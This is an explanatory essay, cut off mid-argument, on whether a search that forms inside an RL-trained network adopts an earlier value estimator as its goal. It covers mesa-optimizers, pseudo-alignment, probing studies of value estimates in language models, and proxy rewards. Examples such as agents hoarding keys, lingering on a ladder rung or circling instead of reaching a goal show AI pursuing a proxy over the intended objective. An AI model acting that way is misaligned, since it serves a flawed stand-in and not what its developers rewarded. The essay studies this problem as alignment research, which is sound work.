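# Whether a learned search takes an earlier value estimator as its goal

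## The question and the parts of a learned search

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, now usually a neural network, by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, the environment or a trainer scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The designers choose the score but don't write a goal into the network, and training keeps whatever internal machinery earns a high score.

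Some of that machinery may turn out to be a search. A network that searches considers several possible plans, rates them and acts on the one with the best rating. It does this even in situations that training never covered, so the standard it uses to rate plans matters a good deal. On one account, training by reward tends to produce, fairly early, a value estimator, which is a part of the network that predicts how well things will turn out. If a search develops later, it may use that estimator to rate plans, and the estimator's shortcuts and mistakes would then become part of what the network pursues. The inheritance claim is that a search that attaches to an existing value estimator takes that estimator as its objective.

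### Reward, return and value

The *reward* is the number that an agent (the network, considered as something that acts) receives at a single step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step from now adds 0.81 to the return.

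An agent cannot observe its return in advance, so it has to predict it. In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto define the value of an action in a given state as the expected return after taking that action and then following a particular policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The value of a position therefore depends on the play that follows. For example, a chess position with a forced win is worth little to a player who will miss the win. An estimator that learned from an agent's old policy can likewise be wrong about the same agent once its policy has improved.

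A *value estimator* is a learned function that predicts the return from a state, an action or a whole plan. A *reward predictor* predicts only the reward at one step. *Evaluator* is the broader term for anything that scores options, whatever the scores measure.

### What counts as a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing search inside a trained network. They call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. Because the definition depends on how a system works internally, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the person who designed it did the searching, and the cap itself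 runs no search.

By this standard the training algorithm is an optimizer too, since it searches over settings of the network's parameters. The criterion it selects by is the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the network that comes out of training also runs a search of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion by which its search selects is its *mesa-objective*. Write B for the base objective, M for the mesa-objective, θ for the parameters and π(θ) for the policy they produce. If the network's search finds the best policy by its own lights, then

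θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)].

M affects the first expression only through the behaviour it leads to. Two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training therefore perform equally well, so performance alone does not favour either one.

In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Evan Hubinger explained why search should be defined by what happens inside the network, even though that is hard to inspect. A network that searches for plans and one that runs on a collection of rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training and then very differently afterwards. He also explained why a selection criterion can be called an objective. When a system picks its outputs from a large space by some criterion, it selects strongly for outputs that meet it, whether or not anyone intended the criterion as a goal.

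The concept of search is less tidy than the definition suggests. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that the usual examples generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow the field, but that people often work differently. They search over the constraints on a problem, or split it into smaller problems, and may never hold a complete candidate in mind. NicholasKees and janus also say they do not know what form the target of a learned search would take. In the usual examples, the target is at least easy to locate. In Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use, it is an evaluation function.

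A search usually has to determine which options are available, what would follow from each, and how good those consequences would be. One reader, commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a section of the 2019 work also published as a separate post, argued that search generalizes well only when the system gets all of this right. The *world model* predicts the consequences, the *evaluator* scores them, and the *selection loop* compares the scores and keeps the best option. The evaluator can be arbitrarily odd even when the world model is excellent and the loop is efficient, and the system will search as competently with an odd evaluator as with a sensible one.

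### An agent that collects keys

In a hypothetical example, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it. If it steps on a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and no other reward. In the training mazes, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent with a key soon runs into a chest. In mazes of roughly this design, trained agents do collect too many keys once keys become common. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the order of events that the inheritance claim requires.

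The network first learns to predict returns. Suppose that an agent holding a key typically uses it to open a chest on the third step. With γ at 0.9, the key is worth about 0.8, and an estimator that gives 1 for opening a chest and 0.8 for each key the agent still holds will predict well. Checking how many chests remain would hardly improve its predictions, because in training there is always one nearby. The agent also seldom holds several keys at once, so it gets little evidence that a third key might be worth less than the first.

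Next, the network acts on these predictions without looking ahead. It scores each available move from what it currently observes and takes the one with the highest score. Each score sums up what usually followed such moves in the past. A step toward a key scores well, so the agent goes for keys.

The definition of an optimizer, taken literally, might already cover this agent, since the agent compares a handful of scored moves. But judging by their examples, Hubinger and colleagues seem to have more in mind. One example is TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search over imagined future states into the calculation of its action values. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network with ordinary value outputs might learn something similar by itself.

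That would be the last stage. The network acquires a loop in which the world model imagines where several routes would lead, the estimator scores each of them, and the loop keeps the winner:

chosen route = argmax over p of V(W(s, p)),

where s is the present state, p a possible route, W(s, p) the course of events that the world model predicts, and V the estimator's score for it. Now put the agent in a maze with many keys and one chest. Within the distance it can look ahead, one route gathers three keys and opens nothing, for a score of 2.4. Another takes a single key to the chest and opens it, for a score of 1. The loop keeps the route with three keys. If the agent goes on choosing this way until time runs out, it finishes with a large collection of keys and no reward.

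Engineers have already built a sequence like this by hand. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* describes a backgammon program whose neural network learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Later versions searched up to three turns ahead and played significantly better as a result. A programmer made TD-Gammon's search choose moves using the network's evaluations, whereas a learned search would have to acquire that connection through training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports mechanistic evidence that an agent trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan without a built-in planner.

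Two essays from the alignment literature come close to describing the whole scenario. In *Value Formation*, an agent starts out as a collection of shallow heuristics that recommend certain actions in certain circumstances. General-purpose search develops later and needs an interim objective that it can start working on at once and that correlates at least somewhat with reward. That objective comes from the goals implicit in the heuristics, so no single value estimator is involved. In *My AGI Threat Model*, a planner uses a world model to predict what would happen and a learned value function to judge whether it would be desirable, but the designers build in this arrangement and the parts learn at the same time. In the inheritance claim, search develops later, as in *Value Formation*, and uses a learned value function to judge outcomes, as in *My AGI Threat Model*.

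### Proxies and approximations

Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if it does well in training while its search selects for something other than the base objective. They distinguish several ways this can happen, two of which matter for a search that inherits a value estimator.

In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective is a different quantity from the base objective but correlates with it in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. The robot cleans the floor and earns a good score until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective is roughly the same function as the base objective, with some error because the network cannot represent it perfectly. A maze agent with this kind of alignment would really select for opened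 chests but might, for example, misjudge how long it takes to get around a wall.

The key-collecting estimator is both an approximation and a proxy. Training fits it to the return, which it predicts well in the training mazes. It is a proxy when used as a target for search, because it ranks routes in the wrong order in a maze full of keys. This affects which remedy would work. Hubinger and colleagues expect approximation error to be less of a problem in networks with greater capacity. But greater capacity alone would do little to correct the value the estimator gives spare keys, since the training mazes hardly ever penalize it. Training in mazes where keys often outnumber chests would help.

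The same paper considers deliberately connecting a hard-coded optimization algorithm to a model that learns to predict the base objective. According to the paper, an advantage of this design is that training selects the model for accurate predictions, even where inaccurate ones would happen to produce good behaviour. The design still does not guarantee robust alignment, because the training data do not fully determine the model's predictions in unfamiliar situations. A search that became connected to an earlier value estimator by accident would have the same problem.

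### What it means to fix the objective

"The evaluator fixes the objective of the search" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the evaluator supplies the starting objective, so the loop ranks plans by the evaluator's scores when it first forms. The second is that the evaluator supplies the working objective, so its scores decide which plan the finished search selects at the end of training. The third is that it supplies a lasting objective, which would have to survive any later training.

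A learned search may start with one objective and end up using another. Suppose the loop first ranks short routes with the estimator, which gives credit for spare keys. As training improves the world model, the imagined routes grow longer until they reach the end of the episode. A route's return then depends only on how many chests it opens, so leftover keys are worthless. If training then builds a reward predictor that counts the chests, and the loop ranks routes by that predictor's output, the score for spare keys no longer affects which routes the search selects, even though it helped the search get started.

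A working objective also need not last. Suppose the search still gives 0.8 for every spare key when training ends. The developers then move the agent to mazes with many keys and few chests and resume training. The estimator repeatedly predicts 2.4 when the agent receives nothing, so training lowers the score for spare keys until the loop selects the route to the chest. If the developers had frozen the parameters instead, the old scores would have stayed in place, but only because there was no further training to change them. The claim worth debating is that an inherited objective would persist even under training that works against it.

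A claim that the objective lasts must also specify whether the planner keeps consulting the same estimator or the estimator keeps giving the same scores. *My AGI Threat Model* assumes that the value function keeps changing after deployment as rewards come in, so the planner keeps consulting the same component while its goals shift. For the maze agent, a lasting objective has to mean lasting scores, because a permanent connection to an estimator that no longer overrates keys would do no harm.

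### The claim as a list of premises

In its full strength the inheritance claim needs all of the following.

1. A network that trains on reward contains a value estimator, and one that predicts well in training, before it contains a search.
2. When a selection loop develops, training connects it to that estimator and does not build it a separate evaluator.
3. The estimator gives high scores to things that accompany high returns in training but can separate from them elsewhere, as keys can from chests.
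4. The estimator's scores decide which plan the finished search keeps. Predicted rewards, fixed habits and the choice of which plans to consider at all do not override them.
5. Picking the plan with the highest score favours plans that the estimator overrates, so its errors do more to shape behaviour than they would in an agent that does not search.
6. The overrated outcomes belong to the agent's goal, and are more than mistakes that it would correct if it knew better.
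7. Further training leaves the estimator's scores, and the loop's dependence on them, more or less as they were.

The first two premises are enough for a starting objective. A working objective also requires the fourth, and a lasting one also requires the seventh. The third, fifth and sixth determine how far the inherited objective departs from the base objective, and so whether there is anything to worry about, because a search that inherited a perfect estimate of the return would pursue exactly what training selected for.

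Writers who accept much of the rest disagree about the seventh premise. Hubinger and colleagues think that mesa-optimizers might first become competent at pursuing proxies and only then, possibly, come to share the base objective. *Value Formation* likewise allows that further training could gradually rewrite the interim objective. On either view, a search could start with the maze agent's preference for keys and lose it before training ends.

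## Why training might attach search to an evaluator it already has

The first two premises of the inheritance claim are that a value estimator forms before search does and that training then connects the two. The main reason to expect this is that networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which estimates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect performance and moves all of them slightly in the direction that helps. Gradient descent keeps changes that help immediately, but it cannot arrange a series of changes that help only when the last one is in place.

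### The incremental argument

A small model makes the argument exact. Suppose that the maze agent chooses its moves by habit, and that the beginnings of a selection loop sit beside the habits. In state s, habit gives each move a the score h(s, a), and the loop gives it the score g(s, a). The agent picks a move with a probability proportional to

exp(h(s, a) + α g(s, a)),

where α is the strength of the connection from the loop to behaviour. At the start α is zero, so the loop has no influence. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives the effect on the expected return J of raising α slightly:

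∂J/∂α ∝ the average over states of Cov(g(s, a), A(s, a)).

A(s, a) is the advantage of a move, meaning how much more return it brings than the agent's average move in that state. The covariance is taken over the moves the agent currently makes, and it is positive if the loop tends to give better moves higher scores.

If the loop has no criterion for selecting routes, its scores are unrelated to the advantage. The covariance is then zero, so training does not strengthen the connection between the scores and behaviour. Without that connection the scores cannot affect behaviour, so training does not improve them either. If the loop instead ranks routes with the key-collecting estimator from the maze example, its scores correlate with the return in the training mazes, and the connection grows from the first update. An estimator that valued spare keys correctly would earn the agent hardly any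 more reward there. The first target of search therefore has to be a signal that the network already computes and that correlates with reward in training, but it need not be accurate anywhere else.

### Ruthenis's interim objective

Thane Ruthenis gives a detailed version of this argument in *Value Formation*. His agent acquires a general-purpose search that takes a description of a desired outcome and returns actions that would bring it about. Ruthenis gives two reasons why training would not aim this search at the base objective straight away. First, the world model may contain no concept of whatever the reward depends on, much as Stone Age humans had no concept of genes. Even if it has the concept, building a goal around it could take many parameter updates, and the search would contribute nothing in the meantime, so Ruthenis concludes that no gradient leads from an idle search to one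 aimed at the base objective. Second, the agent's heuristics hold knowledge about what works that the world model lacks, so he argues that a search that bypassed them would make the agent perform worse.

Ruthenis therefore looks for an interim objective among the parts of the agent that already share a format. Apart from the world model, he finds one such part, a common channel that carries how strongly each heuristic is firing. The agent needs this channel because heuristics conflict. The search begins to receive problems from the heuristics through it. A heuristic for choosing chess moves, for example, has the implicit goal of winning at chess. The interim objective combines all such goals, and Ruthenis expects the agent to eventually merge them into one. The interim objective is a fair proxy for the base objective because the heuristics together already earn a good part of the available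 reward.

So far this supports only the conclusion that search starts with some existing proxy. The signals in Ruthenis's channel are a poor substitute for a value estimate because they register how strongly a heuristic responds to the present situation, whereas a selection loop needs scores for imagined outcomes. The strengths of different heuristics also need not share a scale. To rank plans by the heuristics' combined goals, the search would first have to work out what those goals are, and in Ruthenis's account it spends effort on reverse-engineering the heuristics.

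A value estimator would make that work unnecessary. It gives each state a number on a single scale, and training has already fitted that number to the return. If the world model describes imagined states in the same format as observed ones, the loop can pass them directly to the estimator. An available estimator would therefore probably be the easiest thing to connect to, but this argument assumes that the acting network contains one. If it doesn't, a search might still inherit a proxy, though that proxy would consist of many local goals.

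### Value estimates inside acting networks

Whether the premise holds depends partly on the training method. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two components together, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts the return. These algorithms reinforce actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. After training, the actor can work without the critic.

The most favourable case is a network whose actor and critic share layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes the common design, in which shared layers process the observation and separate branches produce the action scores and the value prediction. Errors in the prediction also adjust the shared layers, so features that help predict the return form in layers the actor uses. But the actor doesn't read the branch that produces the final prediction, so a search developing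 in the shared layers would still have to combine these features into a value estimate. The survey also notes that the features useful for choosing actions and those useful for predicting returns are related but not identical, so shared layers that suit the critic may work badly for the actor.

Other designs give the critic its own network, and the actor may then have little use for value information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) show this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent inspects parts and accepts or rejects each one. The most compact representation that still allows perfect choices has two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". It omits the number of parts remaining, which the critic would need.

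Experiments with trained actors gave a different result. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, and measured how much information about the return each network's activations contained. With PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the actor's representation contained 37% more of this information when the critic was separate than when the two shared layers. The separate critic had influenced which situations the agent visited, and those situations were more informative about the return, while the actor extracted about the same fraction of the available information. This is weak support for the premise, because activations can contain a good deal of information about the return even if the network never combines it into a prediction.

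Much of the current training of language models on reasoning tasks uses no critic, so no part of the network is trained to predict reward. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the trainer samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward could still be predicted from a model's internal activations. It fitted a linear regression (a *probe*) to them and compared the probe's predictions with those of a separately trained critic as large as the model itself. Across four models and tasks that included mathematics, coding and tool use, the probe was competitive with the critic and often more accurate. However, the probe had the advantage of also receiving activations from a sampled response and measures of the model's uncertainty about each word.

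*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes only on activations from before the response begins. On competition mathematics problems, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for predictions from the wording of the question alone. Probes on the same activations predicted how hard the problems were for human students much better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. The signal weakened as models reasoned for longer. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on a group of mathematics tests rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information was still present but harder for a linear probe to read.

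To guide a search, an evaluator has to tell one candidate continuation from another. A forecast made before the response begins cannot do this, because it is the same for all of them. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, come closer by estimating the chance of success at successive points within a response. They found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough for the estimate. Other units tracked how much each new paragraph raised or lowered that chance, and the researchers could use these to guide a search over solution steps.

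In a 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.6%. Recall of facts hardly suffered in the layer where they tested it. This suggests that the model uses its value estimate, but Xu and colleagues list reasons for caution, including that the chosen units may overlap with those that have very large activations. Removing such units would do damage whatever they represented. Xu and colleagues also compared two models trained from the same base model in separate reinforcement learning runs, and found that the positions of their value neurons overlapped more than chance would predict. This may mean that the units acquired their role before training on reward began, as the inheritance claim requires.

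### Whether a search could use the estimate

Researchers can look for a value estimate by training a probe on labelled examples and trying it on many layers. Training has to connect a selection loop to the estimate through reward alone, and the estimate's position in the network matters. If the network passes information through its layers only once, the loop must come after the estimate and also supply imagined states to the layers that compute the estimate. An estimate that forms in the last few layers leaves no room for this, unless the network can run its layers repeatedly or write down intermediate results.

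If a loop did make the connection, it could help immediately. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports an experiment on robot policies trained only to imitate demonstrations, without any reward. Probes still recovered estimates of eventual success from the policies' activations. The experimenters then had one policy propose several courses of action and used the probe to choose among them. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. A second task also improved, and a third barely changed. This is the kind of immediate gain the incremental argument requires, although here people built the connection.

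Unmodified language models often fail to act on such estimates. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on small grid mazes, where the agent sees only neighbouring cells, and on a simulated shopping site. For the mazes, they trained a linear probe to rank moves by the shortest remaining path on the map revealed so far. The probe ranked moves correctly even where an obstacle required a detour, so it was using more than straight-line distance to the goal. In 34% to 58% of maze states, the model chose a worse move while the probe identified the best one. The reverse happened in fewer than 2%. On the shopping site, where the researchers estimated the value of a click from 40 sampled continuations, the model was wrong and the probe right in 40% to 44% of cases.

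Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the estimates. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on behaviour. An edit derived from how activations naturally change with the values of actions worked more reliably, mostly in later layers. When they used the probe to pick the better move and this edit to push the model toward it, the weakest model's success rate in the mazes rose from 14% to 30%. Evidently, researchers can easily read an estimate from a model's activations even if it isn't part of the computation that produces the model's choice.

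*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for gpt-oss-20b in a grid world with a key and a locked door. In three cases it describes, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, and chose it anyway. Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers estimated how much value the model gave up, judged by its own values. This loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model reasoned in writing, so its values may affect its choices partly through the written reasoning. The measurement is rough, though, because the researchers inferred the values from the model's past moves. The values inferred for the model before it reasoned predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

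A connection could still form later. In the incremental argument, training has something to gain when behaviour does not yet exploit a signal, and Luo and colleagues tested their models without any training on the two tasks. There is also some evidence that further training can attach search-like behaviour to an existing representation. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model further trained from it, and found a direction in the base model's activations that precedes backtracking in the reasoning model's text. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activations did not have this effect.

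The later training therefore gave an old representation a new effect. But Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model, and they do not know what the direction represents. It might represent something like "this approach is failing", which would make it a crude evaluator. The direction is also active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, so it cannot be the whole mechanism behind backtracking.

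### Evaluator and search may develop together

The incremental argument assumes that the connection strength α starts at exactly zero. Real networks start with small random parameters, so there may already be a weak connection and a slight accidental correlation between the loop's scores and reward. The correlation leads training to strengthen the connection, and the stronger connection lets training improve the scores, which raises the correlation further. This growth is slow at first and then speeds up. A loop could therefore acquire its own evaluator without ever being so useless that training stalls. An existing estimator would speed this up but would not be strictly necessary.

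*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-studied case of two mechanisms developing together. Singh and colleagues trained two-layer networks to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. A network can do this by finding the matching example and copying its label, or by remembering from training which label belongs to the image and picking it from the two shown. The first strategy appeared early and later gave way to the second. Both used the same components in the second layer, and in this setup the first could not appear quickly unless the second was slowly forming at the same time. The study did not examine search or value estimates, but it shows that one mechanism can depend on parts of another that is still forming, so it may not be possible to say clearly which came first.

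Whether the evaluator existed before the search matters for the inheritance claim because training would shape an evaluator that develops alongside a search differently. Training adjusts a value estimator to predict the return accurately. It would adjust an evaluator inside a search loop according to how well the plans it picks do, so a wrong prediction that doesn't change the choice would get no direct penalty. Such an evaluator could still be a proxy, but nobody could learn the search's later goal by examining an estimator that existed before the search.

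An actor-critic network with shared layers is likely to have a usable value estimate before it learns to search, because predicting returns is easier to learn. It needs no world model, and every episode provides examples, whereas search is of little use until the network can predict consequences fairly well. This argument is weaker for critic-free training, where the estimates that probes recover are by-products and no one has shown that they precede whatever search the model performs. Search could also start with an existing estimator and then reshape it through use, in which case the estimator would have supplied a starting objective and perhaps nothing more.

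### Whether training favours inner search at all

Ivan Vendrov disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that training favors search at all. The usual reason to expect learned search is that it is compact. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training favors simple policies, and that a procedure for finding good actions can be much shorter than a list of what to do in every case. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov replies that this argument measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores the time and memory needed to run it. A network has fixed limits on both, in his illustration 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy, and he thinks a loose bundle of heuristics may well be the better use of it.

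Some of the dispute is about the word "search". John Wentworth, replying to Vendrov, points out that capable problem-solvers rarely list and score many options, and Vendrov agrees but would not call what they do search. He makes an exception for settings such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. In a toy model from Hubinger and colleagues, training has to spread its effort over every environment the agent might meet, while a search at run time can put all of its effort into the present one, so search has more of an advantage as the environments become more varied. The Sokoban agent that learned to plan is consistent with this, as each puzzle has its own layout.

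Networks that can run for more steps also have more computation available. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines language models that reason through repeated internal steps without writing anything down. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched permanently to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Training can evidently produce this kind of internal revision without a programmer building it in. The experiment does not settle whether the model revises by scoring the alternatives with a value estimate.

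Vendrov's objection does not refute the incremental argument, which concerns what a search would attach to if one formed. But the time a search takes still affects when attaching it to an estimator is worthwhile. In the robot experiment, using a simulator to choose among candidates took more than ten times as long as letting the policy act on its first choice. Search would also add little to a very good estimator. If the estimator's scores were the exact values of the best possible play, an agent could take the highest-scoring next move and would gain nothing by looking further ahead. Search is worth the extra time where the scores are wrong, or where they describe weaker play than the agent is now capable of. The conditions that favour attaching a search to an estimator are therefore also conditions in which the estimator is an imperfect guide.

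## What an estimate of future reward measures

Even if a trained estimator predicted the agent's return exactly, its scores would not be rewards, and the two can rank situations in opposite orders. For example, an agent rewarded for being high up gets a large reward at the top of a slide, but the value of being there is low because the agent will soon be at the bottom.

### The Bellman equation

The return from any point is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after. Averaging over what might happen gives the Bellman equation:

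Vπ(s) = E[r + γVπ(s′)].

Vπ(s) is the value of state s to an agent that follows policy π, r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The expectation E averages over the agent's possible moves under π and the states they might lead to. If the discount factor γ is below 1, exactly one function satisfies the equation in every state. The value function is therefore determined by the reward function together with the policy, the discount factor and the environment, not by the reward function alone.

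The discount factor γ alone can reverse an agent's preference between two rewards. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 on the next step and a reward of 2 on the tenth. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.77, so the agent should take the earlier one. With γ at 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.83, so the agent should wait. Designers often choose γ partly to make learning easier, so a search that inherits the estimator may also inherit a preference for earlier rewards that nobody intended.

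Even the best estimate that can be made from what the agent observes depends on the training environment. Suppose the key-collecting agent sees only the cells around it, so it cannot tell a maze full of chests from a maze without any. If 95% of the training mazes where it sees the same cells are full of chests, and a key is worth 0.8 in those and nothing in the others, the best estimate of a key's value is 0.76. That is the correct average over those training mazes, although no single maze has that value. In a new set of mazes with few chests, the estimate would be wrong on average too.

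The equation also shows how to get from values back to rewards. Rearranged, it gives the expected reward in a state as

E[r] = Vπ(s) − γE[Vπ(s′)],

which is the value of the present state minus the discounted value of the next one. An exact value function thus contains information about reward, but in the differences between its scores.

### Whether value should resemble reward

The distinction caused some confusion in the discussion of *My AGI Threat Model*. Its author, Steven Byrnes, had described the inner alignment problem (the risk that a trained system pursues something other than what its training rewarded) as the possibility that the value function differs from the reward function. He added that the two must differ because they take different inputs. In his model, the value function scores concepts in the agent's world model, including abstract ones such as "differentiate both sides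 of the equation".

One reader objected that nobody wants the value function to equal the reward function. The reward function and a world model together define a problem, and the value function should be its solution.

Byrnes replied that the answer depends on how far the planner looks ahead. If the value function evaluates the whole of a long imagined course of action, he thought value should end up more or less a copy of reward. If the planner does not look ahead at all, value should be the expected reward under the current policy. He suggested that people do both. Someone might put on their shoes because they imagine eating candy ten minutes later, after a trip to the store. After many such trips, putting on the shoes may feel worthwhile without any thought of candy.

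The reader did not accept that value becomes more like reward as the planner looks further ahead. For an imagined trip to the candy store, a reward function gives a number for each moment, high for eating the candy, while a value function gives one number for the whole trip. That number should include the slump afterwards, even if the imagined trip ends before it. A planner that could consult the reward function would have little use for a value function, because it could add up the rewards itself. Byrnes answered that an agent in a complicated world has to predict its rewards, which may depend, for example, on whether a person will be pleased. But he agreed to restate his worry as being that the value function might differ from the expected *sum* of rewards.

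By the standard that came out of this exchange, a value function is correct for a given reward function and world model if it solves the Bellman equation for them. The reader later proposed a stricter standard for approximate value functions, which should be accurate on average and also make no, or almost no, catastrophically bad predictions.

The Bellman standard tests only the estimator, not how a search uses its scores. Byrnes compared the value function that guides his planner to a utility function (a fixed ranking of outcomes), except that the reward signal occasionally edits it. Whether a correct estimator is safe in that role depends on how the planner combines the estimator's scores.

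### Means valued as ends

A search can go wrong by treating an inherited estimator's scores as rewards and adding them up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do. The paper covers reward functions that people write by hand or that a system learns from human choices, but the same arithmetic applies to such a search.

The example has three states. The agent earns nothing in the common state, loses 1 per step in the instrumental state, and earns a large reward M in the terminal state. It has two actions, "move" and "stay". Moving from the common state takes the agent to the instrumental state with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental state always leads to the terminal state, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. It can stay in the common or instrumental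 state indefinitely. The aim is to earn as much as possible per step over the long run.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over these 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose a proxy replaces the true reward and differs from it only in the instrumental state, where it gives 1 instead of −1.

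| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | about 0.19 | about 0.21 |
| Go to the instrumental state and stay there | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

The worst possible policy scores highest on the proxy. Reaching the terminal state still gives a reward of 20, but the agent must then spend about 100 steps in the common state with no reward.

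A proxy of this kind arises when value leaks into reward. The instrumental state is one step away from the large reward, so it has a high value despite its negative reward. With these numbers, its value under the best policy exceeds that of the common state by about 18.6, and the value of the terminal state does so by about 19.8. The value function therefore hardly distinguishes between having the reward within reach and collecting it. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ conflates the true reward r with the optimal value function V* to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

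r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*.

In this example, a β of just over 0.06 is enough to make staying in the instrumental state the best policy under the proxy reward. The paper's Theorem 1 generalizes this for the three-state environment. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. For a minimum degree of 0.1, the proof works whenever M is above 900 and ε is below 1/30. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the case with M at 20 shows.

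A search that adds up pure value estimates has a β of 1. Marklund and colleagues also reach a β of 1, by assuming that people choose between single steps according to the value of where each step leads, and that a standard learning method treats these choices as evidence about reward. With enough data, the method learns the value function, up to a constant. This proxy leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for an ε of 1/100. The round trip is worth making only if M exceeds 1, so the proxy fails in nearly every version of the environment where the trip is worthwhile.

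Two features of the environment cause this problem. The agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit some state with high value but poor reward. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments with these features, though their theorem does not cover such environments and they consider their definition of conflation too strict for realistic cases. They point to an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a learned reward function. The agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned function rewarded progress, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

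A learned search may be less likely to fail like this, because the failure would often show up in training. If the maze agent's loop added up the estimator's score at every imagined step, holding one key for ten steps would score 8, while opening a chest immediately would score 1. The agent would then keep its keys in the training mazes and earn nothing, so training would weaken the loop's influence on behaviour. The mistake could survive if the agent could seldom linger in valuable states during training but could do so in a later environment.

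### Adding differences of values

A result from 1999 shows how a search can use value estimates along the way without this problem. It concerns reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the result, begins with a case where shaping fails. A bicycle loses 1 for each move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm similarly rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal and did not penalize it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

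Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving each state a number, its potential Φ(s), and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

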